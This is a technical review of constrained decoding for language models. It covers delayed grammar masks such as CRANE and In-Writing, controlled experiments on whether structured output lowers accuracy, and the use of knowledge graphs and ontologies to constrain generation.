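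Banerjee and colleagues tested nine models on GSM-Symbolic. CRANE scored 2 to 10 points higher than free reasoning and 3 to 18 points higher than masking from the first token. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, CRANE scored 38% and the other two methods each scored 29%. On FOLIO, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.0% with free reasoning, 39.4% with masking throughout, and 46.3% with CRANE. The FOLIO grammar allows comments, so the masked model could also do some reasoning in them.

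CRANE works only if the model uses the marks, and only the prompt encourages it to do so. Nguyen and colleagues' method, In-Writing, relies instead on the end token, which a model normally produces when it has finished. The program discards that token, switches on the mask, and has the model add a JSON record with its answer, which takes 5 to 20 extra tokens.

An earlier version of In-Writing also switched on the mask at an opening brace. The mask often came on in the middle of a solution, probably because braces are common in mathematical notation. Nguyen and colleagues call this premature triggering. Qwen3.5-9B solved 61.9% of the GSM8K problems with this version, compared with 93.4% when only the end token could start the record.

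With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, applying a mask from the first token scored 48.9%, two-pass generation 74.7% and In-Writing 77.9%. Free text scored 66.2% when a program searched it for the words "answer is". Two-pass generation, In-Writing and free text used identical reasoning, so their scores differ only because of how well each method extracted the answer.

The mask can make that step easier. In a multiple-choice question about dancers who swap partners, the model's free text ended with the name "Helga", but in the record it wrote "A", the letter of that option, as the question required. On the last-letter puzzle, the mask also stopped models from putting spaces between letters. Depending on the model, In-Writing was right and two-pass generation wrong on 5% to 12% of the puzzle's questions, and the reverse happened on at most 1.3%.

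Nguyen and colleagues also report scores on GSM-Symbolic up to 32 points above CRANE's, but the scores aren't comparable. Banerjee and colleagues used a solver to check whether each formula was equivalent to the reference. Nguyen and colleagues graded by hand and ignored the difference between ordinary division and division that drops the remainder. One problem asks how long a fog bank takes to cross a city if it covers d miles every t minutes. The reference drops the remainder, so for a 10-mile city and fog that covers 3 miles every 10 minutes, it gives 30 minutes, when the sensible answer is just over 33. Hand grading is arguably fairer here, but it probably explains part of the gap. CRANE's grammar may explain another part, because it has no function for rounding to the nearest whole number.

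It is unclear whether a separate call is better than a switch within one call. Reddy and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH500, where it got 63.2% right when answering freely. Accuracy fell to 51.2% when a mask came on at the answer stage of the same call, but was 62.6% when the record was written in a separate call. They conclude that even a mask on the final answer can do harm. However, a different model wrote the record in the separate call, which could also explain the result. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a single call usually did at least as well as two.

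### How delayed constraints fail

A delayed mask guarantees a valid record only if the model gets as far as writing one. Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, counted how often models do not get that far. Their models mark parts of a text, such as the names of people and companies, by copying the text and putting tags around each name. The mask allows only the next piece of the original text or a valid tag. Reasoning models first write a reasoning block without constraint, and the mask starts at the marker that closes the block.

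Models altered the text in about a third of the outputs without the mask, but with it only 56 of 255,312 outputs (0.022%) failed. In ten of these, the input was a single example and the model never closed its reasoning. The other 46 came from inputs of 64 sentences joined together, and in 28 of those the model ran out of tokens while copying, despite a limit of 18,000. In the worst test setting with joined inputs, 5.5% of the outputs never got past the reasoning.

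Some models may also skip the reasoning block. A program that waits for the closing marker would then never switch on the mask, leaving the whole answer unconstrained. For these models, Štulc and Drchal require the first token to be either the marker that opens the reasoning block or a token that begins a valid answer.

Lower token limits probably cause more failures. CRANE's tests on GSM-Symbolic had a 600-token limit, and only 88% of the formulas from QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length, were valid. With In-Writing, a model that reaches the limit before its end token produces no record. An engineer can prevent this by switching on the mask shortly before the limit, while enough tokens remain for the record. The record will then be valid but may come from unfinished reasoning, so the software should log each forced switch.

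A finished record can also contradict the reasoning before it. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the model concluded "The final answer is $52,500" in its text but wrote "52" in the record. The mask probably allowed only digits in the field, so when the model reached the comma, it could only close the field or write another digit. In another example, the model concluded 0 in its text but wrote 30 in the record. Both conclusions were wrong, so the mismatches didn't affect the score. In the shop, an employee could read a sound explanation for refusing a refund while the payment program reads `{"refund": true}`.

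Reddy and colleagues measured this kind of loss on MATH500 with four models. The second step, which turns the draft into the final record, lost 16% to 27% of the correct answers and corrected at most 3.3% of the wrong ones. Some of the loss may come from notation, since many of the answers are formulas that can be written in several ways. If the draft has to state its answer in a fixed place, a program can compare that answer with the one in the record and repeat the second step when they differ.

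Enforcing the format later does not correct errors of judgement. Štulc and Drchal's models often found exactly where an organization's name began and ended but gave it the wrong label. On one dataset of news stories, the models labelled 31.7% of the organizations they located correctly as places.

Some receiving programs accept nothing before the record. A tool call, for example, may have to consist only of arguments, so the first token belongs to the format. Reddy and colleagues point out that methods like CRANE then become ordinary masking. Writing the draft in a separate call avoids the problem because the tool receives only the output of the second call. A model with a reasoning block avoids it too, if the service removes the block before passing on the arguments. Otherwise, the model can reason only in a field inside the record, and that field has to come before the answer. If the shop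 puts "reason" after "refund", the model decides first and then writes a justification.

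## Does structured output make answers worse? The controlled experiments

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) began the dispute over structured output with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, in which they concluded that format restrictions impair reasoning. On the last-letter puzzle, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for JSON records with a reason and an answer, and in every response the model gave its answer before any reasoning. Later experiments have tried to measure how much of the loss comes from the mask, the prompt and the scoring.

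### The first study and the reply

Tam and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, with four ways of answering:

- free text
- an instruction to use JSON, XML or YAML, with nothing to enforce it
- JSON mode, a setting in commercial services that ensures valid JSON but does not fix the order of the fields
- two-pass generation

Tam and colleagues found that scores on three reasoning tasks usually fell as the format became stricter, and JSON mode did worst in most cases. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better. They suggest that JSON mode helped on these tasks by narrowing the possible answers.

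JSON mode is a poor substitute for a mask built from a schema, which could have forced the reason to come before the answer. Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's schema enforcement, which beat JSON mode by 5 to 10 points on all three reasoning tasks. Schema enforcement scored 2.9 points lower than free text on GSM8K and 1.1 lower on tracking shuffled objects, but 3.0 higher on last letters. Rewording the prompt changed most of these scores by more than those gaps, so the gaps are weak evidence that schema enforcement makes answers worse.

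Some of the other losses look like formatting failures. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% on GSM8K when the prompt asked for JSON and 23.4% when it also specified the fields. The model's JSON failed to parse on 60% of the GSM8K problems, which probably accounts for most of the drop. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors were not the main cause overall, because Llama 3 8B lost 38 points on the last-letters task with almost no parsing errors.

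Kurt read the study's recorded prompts and responses and replied in *Say What You Mean* for .txt, the company that makes Outlines. Llama 3 8B had scored below 10% on the last-letters task in JSON mode. Its prompt included an instruction to use a tool but didn't name one or mention JSON. The free-text prompt did describe the expected answer format.

Kurt also objected to the scoring, in which Tam and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answer from each response. On one set of Llama's free-text responses, the score was 35% with a simple search pattern, 57% with Claude, and 61% with a longer set of patterns that Kurt wrote after reading the failures. Llama had often written the right letters in forms such as "e-S-S-E" or "AAA R". A program that reads free text has to handle these variations, and the comparison did not count that work against free text.

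Kurt then ran Llama 3 8B on the same JSON prompt with and without a mask, and the mask raised the last-letter score from 73% to 77%. In his other reruns, structured output scored 78% against 77% for unstructured output on GSM8K, and 44% against 41% on shuffled objects. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so the four-point gain is six answers, and .txt has a commercial interest in the result. The reruns show that masking didn't cause the score below 10%, but they don't establish that it helps. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024) also found major flaws in the study, though its title leaves open the possibility of harm.

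### Masks on short answers

The loss also occurs outside reasoning tasks. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) tested eleven open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases in a given passage. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and six were instruction-tuned, with further training to follow requests. Outlines enforced a record with a single answer field. The table gives the percentage of outputs that contained the correct phrase.

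| Model | Base, free text | Base, mask | Tuned, free text | Tuned, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5 | 59.6 | 75.1 | 72.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.7 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek | 75.9 | 53.3 | 68.2 | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 75.4 | 58.1 | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| OLMo 7B | 72.0 | 38.0 | 59.4 | 50.6 |
| Phi-3 | – | – | 72.8 | 63.2 |

All six tuned models lost 2 to 11 points of accuracy. Schall and de Melo conclude that base models often benefit from a mask, but three of the five base models lost 17 to 34 points on this task. The scoring also favours free text, since a long answer has more chances to include the right phrase.

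A further test kept the mask but used the prompt written for free text. Mistral's base model fell from 71.5% to 4.6%, while its tuned version fell only from 73.7% to 70.9%. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped masked models more than unmasked ones. A mask evidently works badly when the prompt has not prepared the model for the format.

All eleven models did worse when a "thinking" field was added before the answer. Phi-3, for instance, fell from 63.2% to 36.8%. SQuAD outputs were limited to 64 tokens, and if that limit applied here too, many records would have been cut off before the answer, so the result is weak evidence against reasoning fields.

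Schall and de Melo chose the best prompt separately for masked and unmasked generation. This compares two finished systems fairly, but it can't separate the effect of the mask from the effect of the prompt.

### Separating the prompt from the mask

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) varied the format instructions and the decoding mask separately. They gave ten models a prompt containing the task alone, or the task with a grammar, two worked examples, or both. They ran each prompt that mentioned a format with and without the mask. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and the structured outputs had a place for reasoning before the answer.

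The three reasoning tests were MATH500, 198 graduate-level science questions called GPQA, and 500 logic puzzles called ZebraLogic. Lee and colleagues counted a correct answer even if its format was broken. These are the averages for six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters:

| Condition | Valid format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested in the prompt | 55.7% | 57.3% |
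| Format requested and masked | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Requesting the format lowered scores by 4.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Most of the loss remained even with worked examples and descriptions of the grammar.

Lee and colleagues also tested each of the 72 combinations of open model, task and format for statistical significance. The format had a significant effect in 39 of them, and in 36 of those the effect was already present with the prompt alone. The mask had a significant effect in 15 and was the only cause in 3. These counts make the mask's effect look smaller than the averages do, because an effect of one or two points rarely reaches significance with 198 to 500 questions per test. On average, the mask caused a little over a quarter of the loss.

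Asking for a format probably does harm by changing how much the model writes. In about 110,000 pairs of answers to the same question, the structured answer was shorter than the free one 71% of the time, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers turned into wrong ones least often when the two lengths were similar, and more than 40% of the time when they differed most. The pattern was nearly the same with and without the mask. Some of these changes are due to chance, since each model answered once at a temperature of 1 and might have given a different answer on another try even without a format request.

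The scoring method also affected these results. The average loss on MATH500 was 10.1 points when a program extracted the answers, but 6.6 points when a language model compared them with the reference. The difference arose because the program had missed correct answers written in notation it didn't recognize.

Format requests also lowered scores on writing tasks. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for essays and similar texts in LaTeX, its score from a GPT-5.2 judge fell 13.7 points from 51.5. The score still fell 10.1 points when the markup was removed before judging, so most of the drop came from the prose.

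### Where the mask did harm

Masking has a small effect on average, but some of its effects on mathematics are large. The table shows the change in MATH500 score relative to free text, in percentage points, averaged over the three prompts that describe the format.

| Model | JSON, prompt only | JSON, mask | XML, prompt only | XML, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −6.8 | −12.7 | −6.5 | −10.9 |
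| Qwen3-8B | −9.1 | −15.6 | −4.6 | −9.3 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −4.7 | −3.9 | −4.1 | −12.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −6.3 | −9.8 | −5.7 | −13.6 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −11.9 | −22.8 | −6.0 | −13.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −1.0 | −0.9 | −14.2 | −2.7 |

For Qwen3-32B in JSON, masking nearly doubled the loss. In XML, masking added 4 to 8 points to the loss for every model except Nemotron, which did much better with the mask.

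The XML grammar may explain part of this. It forbids `<` and `>` inside the reasoning because they mark XML tags, so a masked model cannot write an inequality in the usual way. Similarly, a backslash in a JSON string starts an escape code, so the LaTeX command `\sqrt` needs two backslashes, and a mask blocks the ordinary spelling. Such rules would do little harm on logic puzzles but could interrupt a mathematical solution many times. The TypeScript checker caused harm in the same way.

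A badly matched mask can also sharply lower a recent commercial model's accuracy. GPT-5.4 nano scored 88.9% on MATH500 in free text. Its score fell by 2.7 points when it was asked for XML and by 59.4 points with an XML mask. Under the mask, it wrote placeholders in the answer field, such as a promise to proceed by algebra, instead of solving the problems. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues think that OpenAI trained the newer model for structured output in JSON and that the training did not carry over to other grammars. The newer model's JSON scores under a mask stayed close to its free-text scores.

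### Recovering the lost accuracy

Lee and colleagues tried two ways of separating reasoning from format, two-pass generation and hidden reasoning blocks. Two-pass generation raised scores by an average of 6.8 points over a single structured answer. It improved scores significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, and lowered them significantly in 2. Hidden reasoning raised scores more, by an average of 9.2 points, with 43 significant improvements and 11 losses. Eight of the 11 losses were on logic puzzles. Two-pass generation partly restored the writing scores, but hidden reasoning did not.

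On MATH500, Lee and colleagues' two-pass answers scored between 1 point below free text and 3 points above it. Reddy and colleagues' second step had lost far more on the same problems. The two experiments used different models, prompts and scoring. Because Lee and colleagues' judge accepted equivalent notation, much of the earlier loss may have come from formulas that were correct but written differently from the reference.

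### Matched prompts and narrower answers

Six months later, Nguyen and colleagues reported experiments in which masking consistently matched or beat unmasked generation. The experiments accompany their proof that masking can't lower the chance of a correct answer. Ten open models with up to 27 billion parameters solved the problems, and an eleventh, Qwen3-32B, only extracted answers from other models' text. Each comparison kept the prompt and the required output format the same with and without the mask.

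The constraints fall into three kinds. A format constraint enforces the shape of the record and lets the answer be any string. A validity constraint also limits the answer to a range known from the question, such as exactly four letters for a puzzle with four names, or a whole number from 0 to 999 for problems from the AIME mathematics competition. A reasoning constraint prescribes part of the reasoning.

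The table shows last-letter scores, in percent, for two methods: a JSON record with a reasoning field, and In-Writing, which adds a masked record after free reasoning.

| Model and method | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, In-Writing | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, In-Writing | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, In-Writing | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
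| Qwen3-8B, JSON | 75.6 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, JSON | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 |

The format constraint made no difference when the model already followed the format. Qwen3.5-9B scored much higher in JSON with the constraint, because Nguyen and colleagues gave no credit for a correct answer in a malformed record.

The largest gain from a validity constraint was 17.4 points, for Llama 3 8B. In one response, the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". The four-letter rule changed this to "oyaa". In another, the model wrote "H E N E", and the rule removed the spaces. That correction matters only under strict scoring, since Kurt's search patterns would have accepted the spaces, so some of the gain comes from making answers easier to extract. The rule also requires knowing the answer's form in advance, and it will force wrong answers into the right number of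 letters too.

A constraint that excludes the model's natural answer lowers accuracy. In a small trial on film reviews, the prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that allowed only those two words left accuracy almost unchanged, but one that banned them and offered substitutes such as "Favorable" or "Disappointing" cut it by 6 to 9 points.

Nguyen and colleagues' reasoning constraint forced the answer to begin with "Let's think step by step". On GSM8K, this raised the scores of three small models by 1 to 2.5 points and barely affected the others. On AIME problems from 2026, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 81.9% to 84.3%, but Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. Scores varied by 2 to 6 points between runs, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

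### Why the two studies disagree

Lee et al. and Nguyen et al. agree that the format request causes most of the loss. They disagree about whether the mask adds to it, mainly because they define a correct answer differently. Lee et al. counted a right answer even in an invalid record, which tests whether the mask impairs the model's reasoning. Nguyen et al. counted it only in a valid record, which tests whether a program that accepts only valid records would get the right answer.

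Based on Lee and colleagues' averages, about 32% of the unmasked outputs and about 51% of the masked ones would be both valid and correct if validity and correctness were unrelated. Masking would then have been a large improvement by the strict standard, even though the experiment found a small loss.

The experiments also mask different parts of the output. Lee and colleagues' single-pass runs masked the reasoning as well as the answer. In-Writing and two-pass generation mask only the final record, after the reasoning is complete, which satisfies the condition of the proof. Nguyen and colleagues' JSON runs also masked the reasoning, but the gain from repairing malformed records would make any harm from this hard to see.

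The decoding rule differed too. Nguyen and colleagues used greedy decoding on everything except AIME, so there the mask changed the output only when the most probable token broke the format. Lee and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, so the mask had many more chances to change the text.

The strict standard is right for the shop's payment program, which can't use a malformed record. An engineer should still measure lenient accuracy with and without the mask. A lower score with the mask probably means that the grammar blocks something the model needs to write.

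### What each method costs in tokens

Reasoning inside a JSON record usually takes fewer tokens than free reasoning, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that format requests shorten answers. The table shows the average number of generated tokens on GSM8K in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, with accuracy in brackets. All methods used format and validity constraints.

| Model | JSON with reasoning field | In-Writing | Two-pass generation |
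|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 129 (63.4%) | 201 (75.8%) | 190 (74.8%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 159 (90.9%) | 188 (91.4%) | 174 (90.1%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 164 (90.6%) | 281 (91.8%) | 270 (90.6%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 184 (91.9%) | 285 (93.9%) | 259 (92.6%) |

The smallest model scores 12 points higher with the longer free-form reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B scores one point lower with JSON but uses about 40% fewer tokens, so JSON may be the better choice for large numbers of easy questions.

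The figures understate the overhead of two-pass generation. Nguyen and colleagues report that it nearly doubles total token use, and the second model call adds delay. In-Writing needs no second call, and its mask runs only on the short record at the end, whereas a JSON mask must run on every token.

### Field names as instructions

A matched comparison needs the same field names as well as the same prompt. The model writes each field's name before its value, so the name becomes part of the text from which it predicts the value. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) tested whether the wording matters. The reasoning field was named "steps" in one version, and in the other its name was a full instruction to solve the problem step by step and show all reasoning.

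The instruction could appear in the schema shown in the prompt, in the schema that the mask enforced, in both or in neither. Everything else stayed the same, including the order and types of the fields. These are the GSM8K scores, in percent, for five of the seven models:

| Model | Neither | Mask only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1 | 79.4 | 77.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 89.1 | 84.2 | 88.1 |
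| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 | 69.8 | 77.0 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 | 48.5 | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 76.4 | 82.2 | 82.8 |

When only the mask contained the instruction, five of the seven models improved and two got worse, by as much as 12 points. The prompt then describes one field name while the mask forces another, which may have lowered the Llama models' scores. When both schemas contained the instruction, six of the seven models scored higher than they did with the neutral name.

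The results were much less clear on MATH500, where most of the effects could be due to chance. Sampling also changed some of the effects. At a temperature of 0.8, putting the instruction only in the mask lowered the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 13.4 points instead of raising it by 6.4. The experiment shows that names can matter, but Le tested only one alternative wording, so it doesn't show which names to choose. The safest practice is to use identical names in the prompt and the enforced schema, and to test again after renaming a field.

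### Larger models and tool calls

The experiments that found clear losses mostly used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and schemas with one or two fields. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the average scores of three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, rose by 1 to 3 points when the prompt requested a format. This was partly because a reasoning field seemed to help GPT-5.4 nano and Grok on logic puzzles. With a JSON mask, Claude's average rose by 1.6 points and Grok's by 4.3.

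The *OmniStruct* tests compared GPT-4o with and without OpenAI's schema enforcement on 15 datasets, including extraction, tables and mathematics. The score changed by 2 points or less on 14 of them. The loss is therefore probably small for a strong commercial model that writes ordinary JSON, though none of these experiments included the most capable models of late 2026. Model size alone doesn't seem to explain how much a model loses, since Qwen3-32B lost nearly as much from format requests as Qwen3-8B did. GPT-5.4 nano's collapse in XML suggests that training on a particular format matters more, so an unusual grammar needs its own test even with a recent model.

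Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to tool calls. A JSON wrapper around an essay only affects presentation, but a tool's schema contains part of the correct answer, such as the function's name and the types of its arguments. The schema is therefore more like Nguyen and colleagues' validity constraints, and masking should be more useful. The benefit depends on how often the model gets the form wrong. Dang and Ermon's diffusion model gained so much on function calls because most of its unconstrained calls were malformed. GPT-4o, which rarely makes such errors, went from 84.3% to 81.0% on *OmniStruct*'s 400 simple function calls when schema enforcement was on. That difference is 13 calls and could be chance.

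An agent can't avoid the loss of accuracy from the format request by leaving the format out of the prompt, because it needs the tool descriptions to know what it can call. Letting the model reason before the call, without constrained decoding, is probably still the best way to recover that accuracy.

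## Knowledge graphs and ontologies: retrieved text or enforced limits

A schema can require a field to hold a person's name, but it cannot ensure that the person exists. A knowledge graph can supply that limit, because it lists the entities and facts that a system accepts. Engineers can connect one to a language model in four ways, roughly in order of how tightly they bind it:

1. paste facts from the graph into the prompt
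2. do the same, but search only the part of the graph connected to the question
3. store the facts as sequences of tokens, and mask everything else while the model writes a fact
4. compile the graph's ontology into tools that an agent has to use to create or change facts

The first two are static context, and the last two are active constraints.

### Facts in the prompt

Usually, a program finds facts in the graph that relate to the question and adds them to the model's prompt as text. This often supplies knowledge that the model lacks, but the graph's structure may contribute little. Liu and colleagues discuss GraphRAG, a system that sorts the entities in a document collection into communities and writes a report on each. Judges rated its answers as more comprehensive and diverse than answers based on vector search, which ranks passages by similarity of meaning. However, an analysis of the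 claims in the answers found no significant difference between answers based on these reports and answers based on summaries made without a graph.

Even when the prompt contains all the necessary facts, a model does not always keep to them. In *Decoding on Graphs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave graphs averaging about 65 facts to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and had the models reason by writing out one fact after another. Between 11% and 20% of the facts they wrote were missing from the graph or unconnected to the question and the earlier steps.

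### Searching only what is connected

*Path-Constrained Retrieval* (Oladokun, 2025) limits the search instead of the model. The search starts from an anchor, the node in the graph that the agent is currently working on. It collects every node reachable from there by following links, and ranks only those nodes by their similarity to the query. This keeps an agent working on cloud computing from receiving a similar-sounding passage from an unrelated topic.

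On six synthetic graphs of 30 nodes each, every node retrieved this way was reachable from the anchor, compared with 24% to 32% for three unrestricted methods. This is guaranteed by design, since the method can only return reachable nodes. Its top ten results contained 70% of the relevant nodes, while the unrestricted methods found 72% to 80%. The paper's abstract claims a significant advantage over the strongest unrestricted method, but on this measure that method was significantly better. The restricted method did better on the single top result. It found no relevant nodes on the legal graph, although only two queries tested that graph.

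Retrieval that follows paths from an anchor node can never return a relevant node that has no path from the anchor. It is therefore limited by every gap in the graph, and it still doesn't guarantee anything about the output.

### A two-hop question under a mask

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, apply the graph while the model writes. One of their questions asks who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is. The graph is Freebase, a large public collection of facts, and answering takes two hops, meaning two links in a row. The system works as follows:

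1. A program recognizes Ferguson in the question and collects every path of one or two links that starts from him.
2. It writes each path as text, splits the text into tokens and stores them in a prefix tree, in which paths with the same beginning share a branch. These preparations take about 0.3 seconds.
3. A small model, fine-tuned for this task, begins to write a path. A token mask allows only tokens that continue some path in the tree.
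4. When the path is complete, the mask switches off and the model proposes an answer. Beam search produces ten paths in parallel, each with its own proposal.
5. A larger general model reads the question, the ten paths and the ten proposals, and writes the final answer with no constraint.

For this question, the system found a path from Ferguson to one of his children, then to the child's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali, which is the right answer. Without the mask, the small model wrote a path of the same shape that ended with the wrong woman. Even the correct path does not quite prove the answer, since two people can have a child without being married, and the model itself added the step from having a child together to being married.

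Luo and colleagues tested the system on two question sets, WebQSP and Complex WebQuestions (CWQ). Most WebQSP questions can be answered with a single fact, while more of the CWQ questions need several. With GPT-4o-mini as the larger model, the system gave at least one correct answer to 92.2% of the WebQSP questions and 75.8% of the CWQ questions. The best earlier methods in the comparison reached 90.7% and 69.5%, and ChatGPT alone reached 59.3% and 34.7%. This measure is lenient, since about half the WebQSP questions have more than one correct answer and giving one is enough. On F1, which also penalizes missing and wrong answers, the system led by only about one point on each set.

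### What the mask contributed

When Luo and colleagues removed the mask, the share of CWQ questions answered correctly hardly changed, but only 48.1% of the correct answers came with a path that exists in the graph, compared with 100% under the mask. Asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, the unmasked model wrote a path giving his place of birth as Tampa, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". The answer probably came from its training rather than from the path. On WebQSP, both accuracy and the share of real paths fell clearly without the mask.

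For harder questions, the mask's main benefit was a path that a person can check, rather than more correct answers. That matters much more to someone who has to justify a decision from the record than to a user who only wants the answer.

The mask also did little good without fine-tuning. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote paths under the mask without fine-tuning, the system had a correct answer for 28% of the WebQSP questions. A version with 70 billion parameters raised this only to 39%, while a fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters reached 87%. Freebase's relations have names like `people.person.place_of_birth`, which a general model would seldom generate without the mask, so the feasible mass was probably low. The model may also have been unable to identify which relation would lead to the answer.

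Removing the unconstrained last step also lowered F1 on WebQSP from 73.2% to 57.0%, mainly because the system then had to accept all ten of the small model's proposals, many of which were wrong. Leaving out the small model instead and putting all the two-hop paths in ChatGPT's prompt gave an even lower F1 of 52.9%. So the larger model is good at sorting through ten paths but poor at sorting through all of them. Because its output is unconstrained, the guarantee covers the paths but not the answer.

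### Facts between steps of reasoning

Luo and colleagues' system generates a whole path before it reasons in words. Decoding on Graphs alternates between the two, switching the mask on for each fact and off after it, as CRANE does for formulas. At first, the mask allows only facts that mention an entity from the question, which for the Ferguson question would be facts about Ferguson. Once the model has written a fact that names his child, the mask also allows facts about the child. Every fact in the chain is therefore in the graph and connects to the question or to an earlier fact.

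The method needs no fine-tuning, though the prompt contains worked examples and the whole graph for the question. These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | WebQSP | CWQ | 2WikiMultihop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 87.6 | 67.1 | 54.6 |
| Write out facts, no mask | 89.9 | 72.1 | 80.9 |
| Write out facts, mask | 91.1 | 75.6 | 84.0 |

Most of the gain on 2WikiMultihop, where every question needs several facts, came from writing out the steps. Across the three models and three datasets, the mask added 0.5 to 3.4 points. The researchers had removed every question whose graph lacked the answer, so even these modest gains were measured under favourable conditions.

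A mask can ensure that a fact exists in the graph, but the model still has to choose among the allowed facts, and it chooses better when the prompt shows where each one leads. When the prompt contained only the facts that the mask currently allowed, Qwen 2.5 7B's score fell from 92.6% to 86.3% on WebQSP and from 83.3% to 76.2% on 2WikiMultihop.

### Eight hundred million facts

Both systems build a small index for each question, so a program must first find the right region of the graph. *ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, 2025) avoids that step by indexing most of Wikidata, the public knowledge graph behind many of Wikipedia's data boxes. It turns more than 800 million facts into text and stores them in a 95-gigabyte prefix tree on disk. The tree stores tokens, so models with different vocabularies need separate trees. Looking up the allowed tokens added only 1.3% to the time needed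 to generate 4,000 tokens.

The model writes "Fact:" to switch on the mask before generating a fact. To find out when the director of *Slumdog Millionaire* was born, it first generates the fact that Danny Boyle directed the film and then the fact that gives Boyle's date of birth. The program also counts the unused facts below each branch of the tree and closes a branch when none remain, because models otherwise tended to repeat the same fact.

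The system prompt tells the model to answer only from facts it has generated and otherwise to reply "I don't know". The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision is the share of correct answers among those the model gave.

| Questions | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, ReFactX | Precision, model alone | Precision, ReFactX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
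| Mintaka (trivia) | 82.0 | 56.0 | 83.7 | 91.8 |
| WebQSP | 80.5 | 63.5 | 82.1 | 85.2 |
| 2WikiMultihop | 56.5 | 81.0 | 61.4 | 93.6 |
| Central bank's private data | 18.3 | 42.8 | 23.1 | 50.0 |

The same Llama model graded the answers, which is a weakness, but the pattern is plausible. On well-known facts the model did better from memory, and having to find support in the graph made it decline questions it could have answered. The graph helped where the model could not have known the answers. Even there, half the answers it gave about the bank's data were wrong, although the mask ensured that every fact it looked up was real.

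The models were particularly weak at counting, and the two largest got fewer than 10% of the counting questions on the bank's data right. To count a director's films, the model has to generate every one as a separate fact and recognize when the list is complete. Direction also matters. If the tree contains only facts that begin with a film and end with its director, a model that starts from the director cannot reach them, so Pozzi and colleagues added reversed copies of the facts for the bank's data. They suggest handing counts and similar questions to a query engine, which counts exactly but needs someone or something to write the query. Liu and colleagues' survey treats running a query and masking the tokens of a path as separate operations because a query returns a result, while after a masked path the model still has to work one out.

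ReFactX also guarantees less than the other two systems. It ensures that each fact exists, but not that the fact connects to the question or to the previous fact.

### Keys for an agent's memory

The same mechanism works on a much smaller set of strings. An agent with long-term memory usually stores its notes under keywords. A model that writes a keyword freely may produce one that does not exist, and the lookup then fails. In *To Know is to Construct*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) store the existing keywords in a prefix tree and mask everything else. When a new message fits no existing keyword, the program lifts the mask, lets the model write a new one and adds it to the tree. The index grows with the conversation, whereas Luo and colleagues' index is fixed before generation starts.

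In tests on long conversations, a 3-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 28.5% on questions that required notes from several sessions. The score fell to 17.2% when the model wrote keywords freely and the program looked for the nearest existing ones. The researchers tested only models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, and larger models may choose better keywords without help. Valid keys may also be useless, because beam search returns a fixed number of them even when the memory contains nothing relevant.

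### An ontology as a set of tools

An agent that adds facts to a graph can't be limited to an index of existing facts, because new facts won't be in it. The ontology's rules can instead limit what the agent adds. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic control of large language models* (2026) describes how this works in The World Avatar, a system built around a knowledge graph. The ontology's specifications become executable tools, which agents must use to create or change anything in the graph. Agents reach the tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software.

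If the ontology requires every heating step in a chemical recipe to have a temperature and a duration, the tool that adds a heating step can reject any call that lacks either one. The agent then has to go back to the source text and try again. Hong and colleagues also put the airline agent's checks in its tools, but here a workflow derives the checks from an ontology, which reduces the work of writing schemas and prompts by hand.

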